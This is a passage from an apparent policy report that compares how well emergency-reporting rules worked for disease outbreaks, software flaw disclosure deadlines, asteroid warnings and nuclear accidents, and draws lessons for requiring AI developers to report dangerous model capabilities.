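During the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, WHO advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare checked the rules of 187 countries in early 2015 and found that 58 of them, or 31%, had exceeded or disregarded WHO's advice. Of those, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in the affected countries. Australia and Canada were among them, so poor health systems do not fully explain the restrictions. Some of the 58 might have been able to justify their rules under Article 43. But Afghanistan, for example, required travellers to have a medical certificate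 showing they did not have Ebola, which is of little use when symptoms can take 21 days to appear.

Worsnop's *Provoking Barriers* (2017) reported that close to 25% of countries imposed barriers against WHO's advice in each of 2009 and 2014. She argued that declaring an emergency can provoke barriers, because it raises alarm without doing more to deter countries from imposing them. If so, WHO has a reason to hesitate before declaring an emergency, and the affected government has a reason to hope it won't declare one.

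The bans gave other countries a little more time. Colizza (2026), in *Travel control measures during emerging epidemic outbreaks*, reports that restrictions in 2014 cut air traffic from the affected region by about 60%. Her group estimated from a model that this delayed Ebola's arrival by one or two weeks in Europe and by at most about a month elsewhere in Africa. The delay is short because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every two weeks, the number of infected passengers returns to its earlier level about 18 days after a 60% cut in travel.

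A travel ban can be rational for the country that imposes it, because it may give hospitals an extra week or two to prepare. But the affected country bears most of the harm, including any delay in getting the doctors and supplies it needs. Rhymer and Speare point out that countries face no clear penalty for ignoring WHO's advice. A health minister who wants to look decisive can therefore impose a ban with little political risk.

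### New rules in 2025

When governments renegotiated the Regulations after COVID-19, the United States, India, New Zealand, Russia and Malaysia proposed adding a 48-hour limit on assessments to the main article on notification, starting when the Focal Point heard about the event (WHO, 2023). The proposal failed. The final text still starts the 24-hour deadline for notification at the end of the assessment (reproduced by the Council of the EU).

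The amendments that governments did adopt in June 2024 created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to have an authority that coordinates its work under the Regulations. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gave most countries until 19 July 2025 to opt out. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July, citing its sovereignty. The amendments took effect for most other countries on 19 September 2025.

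The rejection did little to change what the United States has to report, because the wording on notification stayed the same. The country's departure from WHO in January 2026 mattered more. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) notes that the United States had been WHO's largest contributor and had also cancelled about 80% of its development agency's global health awards. Thousands of community health workers, who are often the first to notice an outbreak, lost their jobs because of those cuts.

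### Ebola in 2026

The first international emergency under the amended rules came eight months later, in a part of eastern Congo with armed conflict and a busy mining trade. *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say* (Magome, 2026) reports that the first suspected patient known to officials, a health worker in the city of Bunia, died in late April. Field tests on 30 April were negative, but they were for the type of Ebola most common in Congo, and this outbreak involved a rarer type, Bundibugyo.

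WHO heard on 5 May about an unknown illness that had killed four health workers within four days. Laboratory tests identified Bundibugyo virus on 15 May. The same day, Congo declared an outbreak and Uganda announced its first case, in a man who had travelled from Congo. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, but said in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

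In its first outbreak notice, WHO (2026) said it was still following up with both governments about the official notification. So WHO declared the emergency before the notification that is supposed to start the process was complete. An unexplained illness that kills four health workers in four days gets a yes on two of the questions in Annex 2, so Congo's duty to notify probably arose around 5 May, well before the laboratory result. There is no sign that Congo was hiding anything. Fighting made it hard to move samples and investigators, and the first tests had been misleading.

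WHO described a "four-week detection gap", although the dates it gave are 19 days apart. The true gap may have been longer. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) found that an outbreak-tracking service had logged reports of illness resembling haemorrhagic fever before the declaration. They also saw signs of substantial undetected spread.

WHO itself acted much faster than in 2014. It declared the emergency 12 days after the first alert. According to Völkerrechtsblog, this was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening the expert committee. The committee met two days after the declaration (WHO, 2026).

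Other countries imposed travel bans almost as quickly, despite WHO's advice against closing borders. By 28 May, 15 countries had imposed some restriction, according to the head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) in Cullinan (2026), *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*. The United States barred foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. Canada barred residents of all three for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reports that the Dutch airline KLM cancelled flights to Uganda's main airport because other countries' entry rules also applied to its crews. The European Union declined to impose restrictions, even after the United States urged European countries to do so.

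South Sudan had no cases when these bans began. Punishing a whole region this way is unfair and gives its governments mixed incentives. South Sudan had less to lose by reporting a first case, since the largest economies had already shut out its travellers, but it had also learned that having no cases would not protect it from bans.

Uganda has the strongest grievance. It announced its first case on the day of the laboratory result, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) commended it for controlling the disease, with no new cases since 16 July. The American restrictions were still in place on 21 July, when Africa CDC asked for their removal, according to AFP's *Africa CDC says US should lift Ebola travel restrictions on Uganda* (2026). WHO (2026) reported that France notified it on 24 June of an infected doctor who had returned from Congo, yet none of the bans on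 Reuters' list three weeks later applied to travellers from France. One imported case is a smaller risk than an outbreak, but France could also report it without worrying much about the consequences.

Countries that report are also supposed to get help, but that reward was unreliable too. Cullinan reports that donors had pledged almost $500 million by 25 May, but that some then withdrew their offers, reducing the total to around $290 million three days later.

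WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases in Congo and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. Prompt declarations did not contain the outbreak, which occurred in a war zone and involved a virus with no licensed vaccine.

| Case | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| China, SARS, 2002–03 | Concealed cases for months | No grade; the old rules did not cover SARS |
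| Mexico, influenza, 2009 | Answered WHO in a day and stayed open as costs rose | Kept under pressure |
| Guinea, Ebola, 2014 | Notified WHO about three months after the first case, mostly because of late detection | Kept late |
| China, COVID-19, 2019–20 | Replied to WHO late; held back the genome | Kept late and in part |
| South Africa, Omicron, 2021 | Reported at once, despite earlier bans | Kept under pressure |
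| Congo and Uganda, Ebola, 2026 | Announced cases on the day of laboratory confirmation; WHO still following up on formal notification | Kept in part |
| Other countries' restraint on travel, 2009–26 | Close to a quarter ignored WHO's advice in 2009 and 2014; more bans in 2021 and 2026 | Broken by many, kept by most in 2009 and 2014 |

### Did the Regulations help anyway?

The contrast between SARS and COVID-19 is the best argument that the new rules improved reporting. Chinese officials tried to control the news in both outbreaks. With SARS, about three months passed between the first known case and China's first report to WHO. With COVID-19, China replied to a request from WHO within about a month of the first known cases, and within three days of WHO learning about the outbreak. That reply, in January 2020, was late, but the old rules would not have required China to reply at all.

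WHO's right to use unofficial reports probably did more to get governments to report outbreaks than the 24-hour deadline. *Global Public Health Surveillance* predicted this, because a government gains less from hiding an outbreak that WHO can learn about from other sources. The longest delays became rarer. Kluberg and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year before 2007 that took more than 102 days to discover, and none afterwards. Outbreaks that took more than 117 days to be reported publicly fell from 2.4 a year to 0.75.

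The internet could account for much of this, since Wuhan's notices would have leaked in 2019 even without the Regulations. But a leak does not oblige a government to reply. The Regulations gave WHO the right to demand an answer and gave other countries a date from which to measure the delay.

An AI regulator would find the same right much less useful. Patients' doctors and relatives talk about an outbreak even when a government hides it, but an unreleased model may leave no trace outside the company.

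## Do disclosure deadlines for software flaws hold?

Anyone who buys a phone or a copy of Windows can inspect it, which isn't true of an unreleased AI model. Outsiders find many of the security flaws in commercial software this way, and they have had written rules for handling them since at least 2000. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, which then has until a deadline to write a patch, an update that removes the flaw. After the deadline, the finder publishes the details, usually whether or not a patch exists.

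Keeping a flaw private at first protects users, because attackers could use the details before a patch exists. A deadline also protects them, because without one the software's maker may leave the flaw open for months while somebody else discovers it.

### Forty-five days or ninety

CERT/CC (2000), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between people who find software flaws and the software's makers, announced a 45-day disclosure deadline in October 2000. The wording has barely changed since. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC commits to publishing flaws after 45 days "regardless of the existence or availability of patches". The centre may choose another date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair requires changing an established technical standard.

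The best-known deadline is 90 days, set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. Under its *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021 until November 2026, if a maker shipped a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. A maker that needed slightly longer could ask for 14 days' grace. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, the limit fell to seven days, with three days' grace.

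Project Zero has changed its rules twice since the summer of 2025. In July, Willis (2025) announced that the team would list every report publicly within about a week, naming the maker, the product and the deadline but no technical details. He wanted to speed up fixes that pass through several companies. For example, a chip maker may fix its driver, while the phone makers that use the chip take months to pass the fix on to customers.

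Silvanovich (2026) announced a second, bigger change on 13 November in *Policy and Disclosure*. Project Zero would publish each flaw exactly 90 days after reporting it, with no grace period. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team will still make exceptions for flaws that attackers are exploiting, flaws that are already public and, rarely, hardware. It will also publish early if the maker asks.

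Even before the limit falls, the new rule is harder on slow makers. If a maker patches a flaw on day 83, its users now have until day 90 to install the patch before the details come out, instead of until day 113. A maker that patches on day 47 gains 13 days, because the details now come out on day 90 instead of day 77.

### One Windows flaw on the calendar

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists a Windows flaw that the team reported to Microsoft on 17 July 2025. The 90-day deadline fell on 15 October. Microsoft released its fix on 28 October, day 103, one day before the grace period ended. Under the rules of the time, details of the flaw were due to be published on day 120, 14 November, giving users 17 days to install the update.

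With the same repair time, other rules would have produced very different results.

| Rule | Details come out | Compared with Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days, if attackers were using the flaw | 24 July | 96 days before |
| Project Zero from 2028, 30 days | 16 August | 73 days before |
| CERT/CC, 45 days | 31 August | 58 days before |
| Project Zero from February 2027, 60 days | 15 September | 43 days before |
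| Project Zero from November 2026, 90 days | 15 October | 13 days before |
| Project Zero in 2025, with grace | 14 November | 17 days after |

Microsoft would presumably have worked faster with less time. Project Zero is betting that most makers will.

### How often makers meet the deadline

Project Zero (2019), in an FAQ it updated in July 2025, counted 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline. It had published 95 of them before a patch was available, which it reports as a success rate of 95.5%.

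That figure counts patches that arrived during the grace period as on time. Of the 1,927 flaws since February 2015, when the grace period began, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days, or about 85%. They fixed another 238 during the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 unpatched. Subtracting these figures from the totals shows that before February 2015 makers missed the deadline for 35 of 204 flaws, so they met it about 83% of the time. Makers therefore met the 90-day deadline about as often after the change as before it, and the grace period's main effect was that slightly late patches counted as on time.

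The grace period was a concession to large companies. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Project Zero had also published flaws in Apple's software at the deadline. That February it introduced the grace period and stopped deadlines from falling on weekends and public holidays, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

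The record for 2026 is worse. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that by 3 November the deadline had passed for 46 of the flaws reported that year. Makers had fixed 37 on time and three up to 11 days late. The other six, or 13%, were still unfixed, compared with 3% for the decade to July 2025.

Five of the six were in Google's own Pixel phones or its Android software, and two of those had been open for 231 days. Google had met the deadline for only one of the seven listed Pixel and Android flaws that had reached it, while Samsung's phone division had met it for eight of nine. Google fixed three flaws in its browser engine within 58 days, so the problem seems to lie with its phones rather than the whole company. These numbers are small, but Google is the one maker that employs Project Zero, the team that set the deadline. Project Zero lists Google's failures along with those of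 other companies.

### Why the rule mostly enforces itself

Suppose rushing out a patch would cost a software maker $1 million, and public details of an unpatched flaw would cost it $5 million in lost customers and emergency work. The maker should rush the patch if it thinks the chance of publication is above 20%. Project Zero has kept that chance close to 100%. By its own count, it had extended deadlines in only ten of 2,103 cases.

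Under a disclosure deadline, the finder decides whether to publish the flaw and needs no court or regulator to do so. Publishing costs the finder little, because the maker bears most of the cost, including overtime and lost sales. By contrast, a company that promises to pause AI training has to act and bear the cost itself.

Google's researchers had worked without deadlines for more than a decade before Project Zero, and many fixes took over six months. After Project Zero began setting deadlines, one software maker responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero does not name either company, and both might have improved anyway. It also acknowledges that some makers prioritized its reports over flaws reported without a deadline, so some of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes.

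One objection to deadlines is that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Project Zero answered that a report usually describes only one link in an exploit chain, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find another flaw just as easily. It also argued that few flaws were involved and that patches usually followed soon after the deadline. The argument was reasonable when there were a few dozen cases and the attackers were human.

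### Meltdown and Spectre

The longest of Project Zero's ten extensions ended in a leak. On 1 June 2017 the team told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that let one program read another's private data. The flaws arose because processors save time by guessing which instructions come next. Chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies all had to work on the repairs, which were far from finished when the 90 days ended on 30 August. The companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018.

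Linux developers work in public, so anyone could watch them make the repairs. Outsiders noticed a large, hurried change to how Linux protects its memory. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why AMD's chips did not need the change, and in doing so gave a clue to the flaw. The technology news site The Register published a story on 2 January, other researchers began to reconstruct the attack, and the companies disclosed the flaw on 3 January, six days early.

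By then Google had protected its own cloud service, but several smaller cloud companies learned about the flaws from the news. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the US government before the leak, because it had no sign that attackers were using the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba. CERT/CC had not been in the group either. It first advised the public to replace the processor, but soon withdrew that advice and recommended installing updates instead.

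A few large companies had decided whom to tell, and mostly chose each other. Project Zero now normally refuses to share reports with third parties, citing leaks, slower patches and inconsistent criteria for who gets included. But a stricter embargo would have left even more companies unprepared.

### EternalBlue

Disclosure deadlines do not help if the finder wants to keep the flaw secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Windows file sharing and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. According to The Washington Post, the agency used the tool for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained the agency's hacking tools.

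Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting it, a month later. On 12 May criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. Attackers used it again in June in the costlier NotPetya attack. The patch was two months old when WannaCry struck, so the organisations that had not installed it share the blame, but Microsoft could have started work on the patch years earlier if it had been told about the flaw.

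The US government already had a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh the flaw's value for spying against the danger to the public. It published the current rules in November 2017, after both attacks. The rules favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and require officials to reconsider each flaw they keep secret every year. However, the NSA runs the secretariat, and agreements with outside suppliers can keep a flaw out of the process. The government has never said whether it reviewed the flaw behind EternalBlue through this process.

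Project Zero gains nothing by keeping a flaw secret, whereas the NSA gathered intelligence through a flaw in Microsoft's software for as long as Microsoft was unaware of it. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous capability is closer to the NSA's position if the capability also makes its model more useful.

### Log4Shell and China's 48 hours

Since 1 September 2021, China has required makers to report any flaw in their products to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. People who find a flaw may not give unpublished details of it to foreign organisations other than the maker.

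On 24 November that year, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company, privately reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain it. Log4j is a free tool that programs use to record what they do. The flaw, later called Log4Shell, let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. Details spread publicly on 9 December, as Apache was finishing its patch.

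Chen had done what a finder is supposed to do under coordinated disclosure. Two weeks later, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it. The regulations require makers to report flaws to the ministry within 48 hours but only encourage other finders to do so, so Alibaba may not have broken the rule. Even so, other Chinese companies could see that telling only the maker was risky.

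A government that learns of a flaw early can warn hospitals and power companies, or it can exploit the flaw itself. Microsoft argued in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the new rule. This is an inference, and Microsoft is one of those hackers' targets, but EternalBlue shows why the worry is reasonable and why it applies to other governments too.

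### What AI has done to the deadlines

AI models have made flaws much easier to find. Silvanovich wrote that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. On 3 November Apple had 33 open reports from the team, ten of which had arrived on one day in August.

The more finders there are, the less time a flaw is likely to stay secret. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each month of finding a given flaw. Over three months, the risk is 14%. If better tools raise the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month risk is 66%, and cutting the deadline to one month brings it back to 30%. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders are increasingly discovering the same flaws. From 1 January 2027, the company will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious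 flaws and 45 for others.

One embargo had already failed in the spring. Hyunwoo Kim reported Dirty Frag, a flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux computer, and the developers agreed to keep it secret until 12 May. On 7 May an unrelated developer who had found a similar flaw accidentally broke the embargo, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Kim then published before all the patches were ready. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes the major Linux distributors hurrying to release patches.

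Some experienced developers think secrecy has lost most of its purpose. Valsorda (2026) argued in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that attackers no longer need to read a published report because they can ask their own AI model. Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, thinks the hard part is now working out which reports are real. Silvanovich still sees some short-term benefit in secrecy, which is why Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages. The makers she consulted had warned that a sudden cut could expose users, and that companies with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying.

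Many makers are far from meeting the 2028 limit. They had fixed 57 flaws by 3 November, 36 of them within 60 days but only 19 within 30.

Volunteers are under more strain. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In February 2026 he stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because fake ones written by AI were overwhelming him. Reports then came back in large numbers and were mostly accurate. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told a technical meeting in October that each report takes hours or days to assess, while the fix is usually quick. Disclosure deadlines can do little to shorten that assessment, because they were designed to hurry companies that were stalling.

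Repairs have fallen far behind reports, according to Anthropic's own figures. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to free software projects and knew of 97 patches, according to its dashboard as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws, of which maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. The share with patches had doubled to 12%, but the number without a known patch had tripled to 4,458. Some of these are recent, and some will turn out to be harmless or false, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without the independent check it arranged for the rest. Even so, at least 967 of the flaws reported by 22 May had no known patch more than five months later.

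Anthropic's policy set a 90-day deadline for these reports. In November the company disclosed that it had not published some of the serious flaws that had passed the deadline. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and said it would begin publishing in January. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its deadlines in special circumstances, and leniency was probably sensible here. Releasing hundreds of unpatched flaws at once would have endangered users, and the threat of bad publicity puts little pressure on volunteers, who have no sales to lose. AI has also undermined Project Zero's old defence of publishing, which depended on flaws being few and taking attackers a lot of work to exploit.

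OpenAI has suggested letting the people who maintain the software decide who hears about a flaw first. It drew up a five-stage plan after a two-month response to two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). A security firm had found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, had independently found both. OpenAI and its partners told the White House and the US cybersecurity agency before telling the public, which Intel did not do in 2017. Under the plan, maintainers first confirm the flaw and test a fix. They then warn companies that need time to prepare, bring in governments, tell a wider group, and help users after the patch is out. The plan sets no deadline, and OpenAI is still asking others how long one should be.

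### Europe's 24-hour rule

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers that learn attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a patch or other remedy becoming available. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the warning goes to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team, which normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold.

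The website for reports was not yet available eight days before the reporting duty began, according to Brombach (2026) in *CRA Reporting*. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that it was running by 14 September. The notifications are confidential and ENISA does not appear to have published any totals by early December, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether makers are complying.

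Europe's rule for software requires a report only when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used the flaw. A maker that discovers a serious flaw in its own product but sees no sign of an attack does not have to report it under this rule. Brombach adds that problems confined to a company's development systems count only if they could compromise products in use. Most of the new AI laws have the same gap.

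More than 50 security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that the law would tell many governments about unpatched flaws early, and that government spies could exploit the flaws or hackers could steal the information. The final law lets a national team delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, which only partly addresses the concern.

Fast reporting also does not make customers install patches. In an ENISA survey, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems (Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*). If that does not improve, many systems will still be unpatched two months after Project Zero publishes a flaw's details under its 30-day rule.

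| Case | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' 90 days, 2015–25 | Fixed 85% of flaws on time and 12% during the grace period | Kept by most; kept late by some |
| Project Zero's promise to publish | Published 95 unpatched flaws; extended ten deadlines | Kept when it cost little |
| Google's Pixel and Android flaws, 2026 | Fixed one of seven on time; five still open | Broken for most |
| Meltdown and Spectre deadline, 2017 | Project Zero let the 90 days pass to allow complex repairs | Changed before it applied |
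| Meltdown and Spectre embargo, 2018 | Held for seven months, then broke six days early | Kept in part |
| NSA and EternalBlue | Told Microsoft only after losing the tool | No grade; nobody outside knows whether a review took place |
| Alibaba and Log4Shell, 2021 | Told the maker privately and lost a government partnership | Kept; unclear whether Alibaba foresaw the cost |
| Anthropic's 90 days, 2026 | Left some serious overdue flaws unpublished | Kept late at best |
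| EU 24-hour duty, 2026 | In force, with no public figures | No grade |

### Would a deadline work for a dangerous AI capability?

A disclosure deadline works because a flaw's details only need to stay private until users have installed the patch. After that, they are of little use to an attacker. A dangerous AI capability can't be patched in this sense. A developer can restrict the model or add safeguards, but the model still has the capability, and somebody may get around the safeguards. The details of a biological weapon may never become safe to publish, because the human body can't be patched like software.

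The more serious problem is that the company that finds a dangerous capability is usually the one that built the model. Microsoft hurries to fix flaws because Google can embarrass it by publishing them, but nobody can put that pressure on a developer that finds something alarming in its own unreleased model. Even outside testers invited by the developer often need its permission to publish. The 2024 proposal for reporting dangerous AI capabilities cannot provide an independent finder when no outsider has access to the model. Google's record with its own phones suggests that even a respected internal team with a public deadline may not get its company to act on time.

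Something like Project Zero becomes possible once a model is on sale and outsiders can test it freely. Testing at that stage comes late for a model whose danger lies in public use, and it can't prevent a model from attacking other companies while still in the laboratory.

Hacking ability is a partial exception, because it shows up as flaws in particular products. OpenAI found that Astra could exploit two unreported flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Chrome's maker could be given a deadline to fix each one. Developers can use such a model to find and report flaws before they release it. But Anthropic's figures suggest that most of the reported flaws would still be unpatched after a head start of a few months. Zorz points out that the head start may also be short if the tools available to attackers are close behind the models used to find the flaws.

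Project Zero's weekly list would transfer to AI more easily. Within a week of finding a possible cyber or biological capability, an AI developer could announce the discovery, its date and the deadline for the developer's next decision, without giving technical details. OpenAI did roughly this for Astra, though no rule required it. The announcement would give attackers very little information and would let outsiders measure any delay from the date of discovery.

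A developer that thought even this too revealing could copy Anthropic, which publishes a cryptographic hash of each flaw report before it releases the details. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but anyone who later sees the document can check that it matches. An AI company that published a hash of a test result in June could not later pretend that it had learned of the danger in September. It could still leave a result out of the list, and an outsider would have no way to notice.

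## Which other emergency agreements were kept?

The rules for asteroid warnings worked in 2025, partly because no space agency can hide an asteroid from other people's telescopes. The treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, which are easier to hide, has a much weaker record. An AI company can also hide a worrying test result by leaving it out of its public list. Biologists have twice halted their own experiments for fear of what they might create, which is closer to what AI developers promise to do.

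### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a UN-backed group of observatories and orbit specialists. It must issue a warning if an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The warning goes to the UN's space office, which informs governments, and to a group of space agencies that advises on missions to deflect asteroids.

A telescope in Chile spotted 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid passed closest to Earth. Three centres in the United States and Europe separately calculated the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Their estimates started at about 0.05%, and by 27 January all three were above 1%.

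*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) gives the times of the messages that followed. NASA told other US agencies on the evening of 28 January. IAWN notified the UN and the space agencies at 9:23 p.m. Washington time on 29 January, its first such warning outside an exercise, and the UN told governments the next day. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3% and said the blast could cause damage up to 50 kilometres away.

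The chance then rose to 3.1% on 18 February. Astronomers could only narrow the asteroid's position in 2032 to a long strip. Suppose the strip is a million kilometres long, every position in it is equally likely, and Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies inside it. The chance of a hit is then about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the strip no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. This happened within days, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004% on 24 February.

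IAWN had prepared people for the rise by saying in its first notice that the figure could reach "a couple tens of percent" but was more likely to fall. On 4 February, IAWN (2025) also agreed to issue its next formal notice if the chance passed 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April.

NASA said little at first because it feared overdramatising a threat that would probably disappear, while the European Space Agency published more and sooner. Both told reporters that a 1% chance of impact was also a 99% chance of a miss. Borzych found most of the coverage accurate. In the worst error he describes, a newspaper redrew an amateur's map of possible impact sites, adding several countries, and smaller papers copied the new version.

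Hardly anyone would have gained by staying silent. NASA would have avoided a month of questions and the risk of appearing to raise a false alarm, but the observations and the odds of an impact were already on public websites. More than 60 observatories and other facilities were publishing measurements, so an agency that hid the danger would soon have been caught. Agencies that search for asteroids also benefit from public interest in them.

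Practice is the best alternative explanation. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) reports that the people involved routinely rehearse the whole process, from discovery to impact or all-clear. Rehearsal probably made the notices quicker and clearer, but it did not lead the agencies to take the more expensive step of starting to plan a deflection mission.

Under the guidance, space agencies were to begin planning if an object wider than 50 metres had more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. 2024 YR4, at roughly 60 metres, met all the conditions. On 5 February the agencies decided that it was too early to recommend specific missions and that they would wait for more data. The guidance was not binding, and waiting was sensible because the agencies expected to lose little time. In exercises, though, they had usually started planning at a much lower risk.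 Borzych recommended changing the exercises and guidance to match what the agencies had actually done.

The 1% threshold was also reached too late for the Goldstone radar in California to observe the asteroid. The radar could have settled the question fastest and might have ruled out an impact within days, but its operators would have needed to hear about the asteroid by about 28 December. By the time IAWN sent its warning, the asteroid was out of radar range. NASA and IAWN have since tested earlier automatic alerts for specialists. A threshold that suits a warning to governments can be too high for alerting the specialists who could check the finding.

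### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had guidelines on reporting radioactive releases, but they were not binding.

Governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It requires a country to "forthwith notify" the IAEA and any country that may be affected. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send details such as the weather, the contents of the release and its likely path. Each country must have a contact point available at all hours.

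The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, in amounts that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another country. The treaty does not define that phrase or specify how many hours "forthwith" allows. For lesser accidents, countries "may" notify others. The treaty sets no penalties, and a country can opt out of sending disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. It also does not give the IAEA the right to demand an answer about a suspected accident, as the World Health Organization can about a suspected outbreak.

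In March 2011, a tsunami disabled Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant and caused the most serious nuclear accident since Chernobyl. According to the IAEA (2011), Japan provided information under the article on voluntary notification. Notification is mandatory even for releases that "may" become significant for another country, which would have been hard to rule out in the first days, when several reactors were out of control. Japan could still argue that the fallout abroad was too weak to matter. Few accidents will clearly trigger the mandatory article if Fukushima did not.

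Fukushima is also weak evidence about whether countries report accidents when they would prefer not to. People around the world were watching the disaster on television, so Japan could not have kept it secret.

### The ruthenium cloud

In October 2017, monitoring stations in most European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal produced in nuclear reactors. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* describes the levels as considerable but harmless. The highest was just over 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or about one radioactive decay every seven seconds in a cubic metre of air. No country said the ruthenium had come from its territory.

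The IAEA collected measurements from its members but could not identify the source of the release. In its report of 13 October, quoted by the volunteer radiation-monitoring group Safecast, the agency said this was impossible "without factual reporting from a State of the origin of the release". It therefore needed information from whichever country had chosen not to report.

Scientists investigated further on their own. They reviewed 1,300 measurements and relied heavily on Romania's dense network of air filters, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*. The evidence pointed to Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex that was due to supply radioactive material for a physics experiment called SOX. The organisers cancelled SOX several months after the release because Mayak could not meet their specifications.

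Russia denied responsibility. Its state nuclear company, Rosatom, said that the national regulator and an international inquiry had inspected Mayak and found nothing, according to Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia*. The data do not fit another theory, that a satellite burned up on re-entry, because that would have left the ruthenium more concentrated at high altitude and the researchers found the opposite.

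The Soviet Union admitted to Chernobyl within three days, before any notification treaty was in force, but nobody admitted to causing the ruthenium cloud in 2017, when a treaty had existed for three decades. Chernobyl was too large to deny once Sweden had detected it, while the ruthenium cloud was small enough for denial to work. If the cloud did come from Mayak, Russia avoided embarrassment and questions about the plant by not admitting it.

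Russia's silence may not have broken the treaty, because harmless levels are not of "radiological safety significance". But whoever was responsible would have had to judge the risk to other countries before anyone abroad had measurements, and nobody outside could check that judgment. AI developers have similar discretion when they decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

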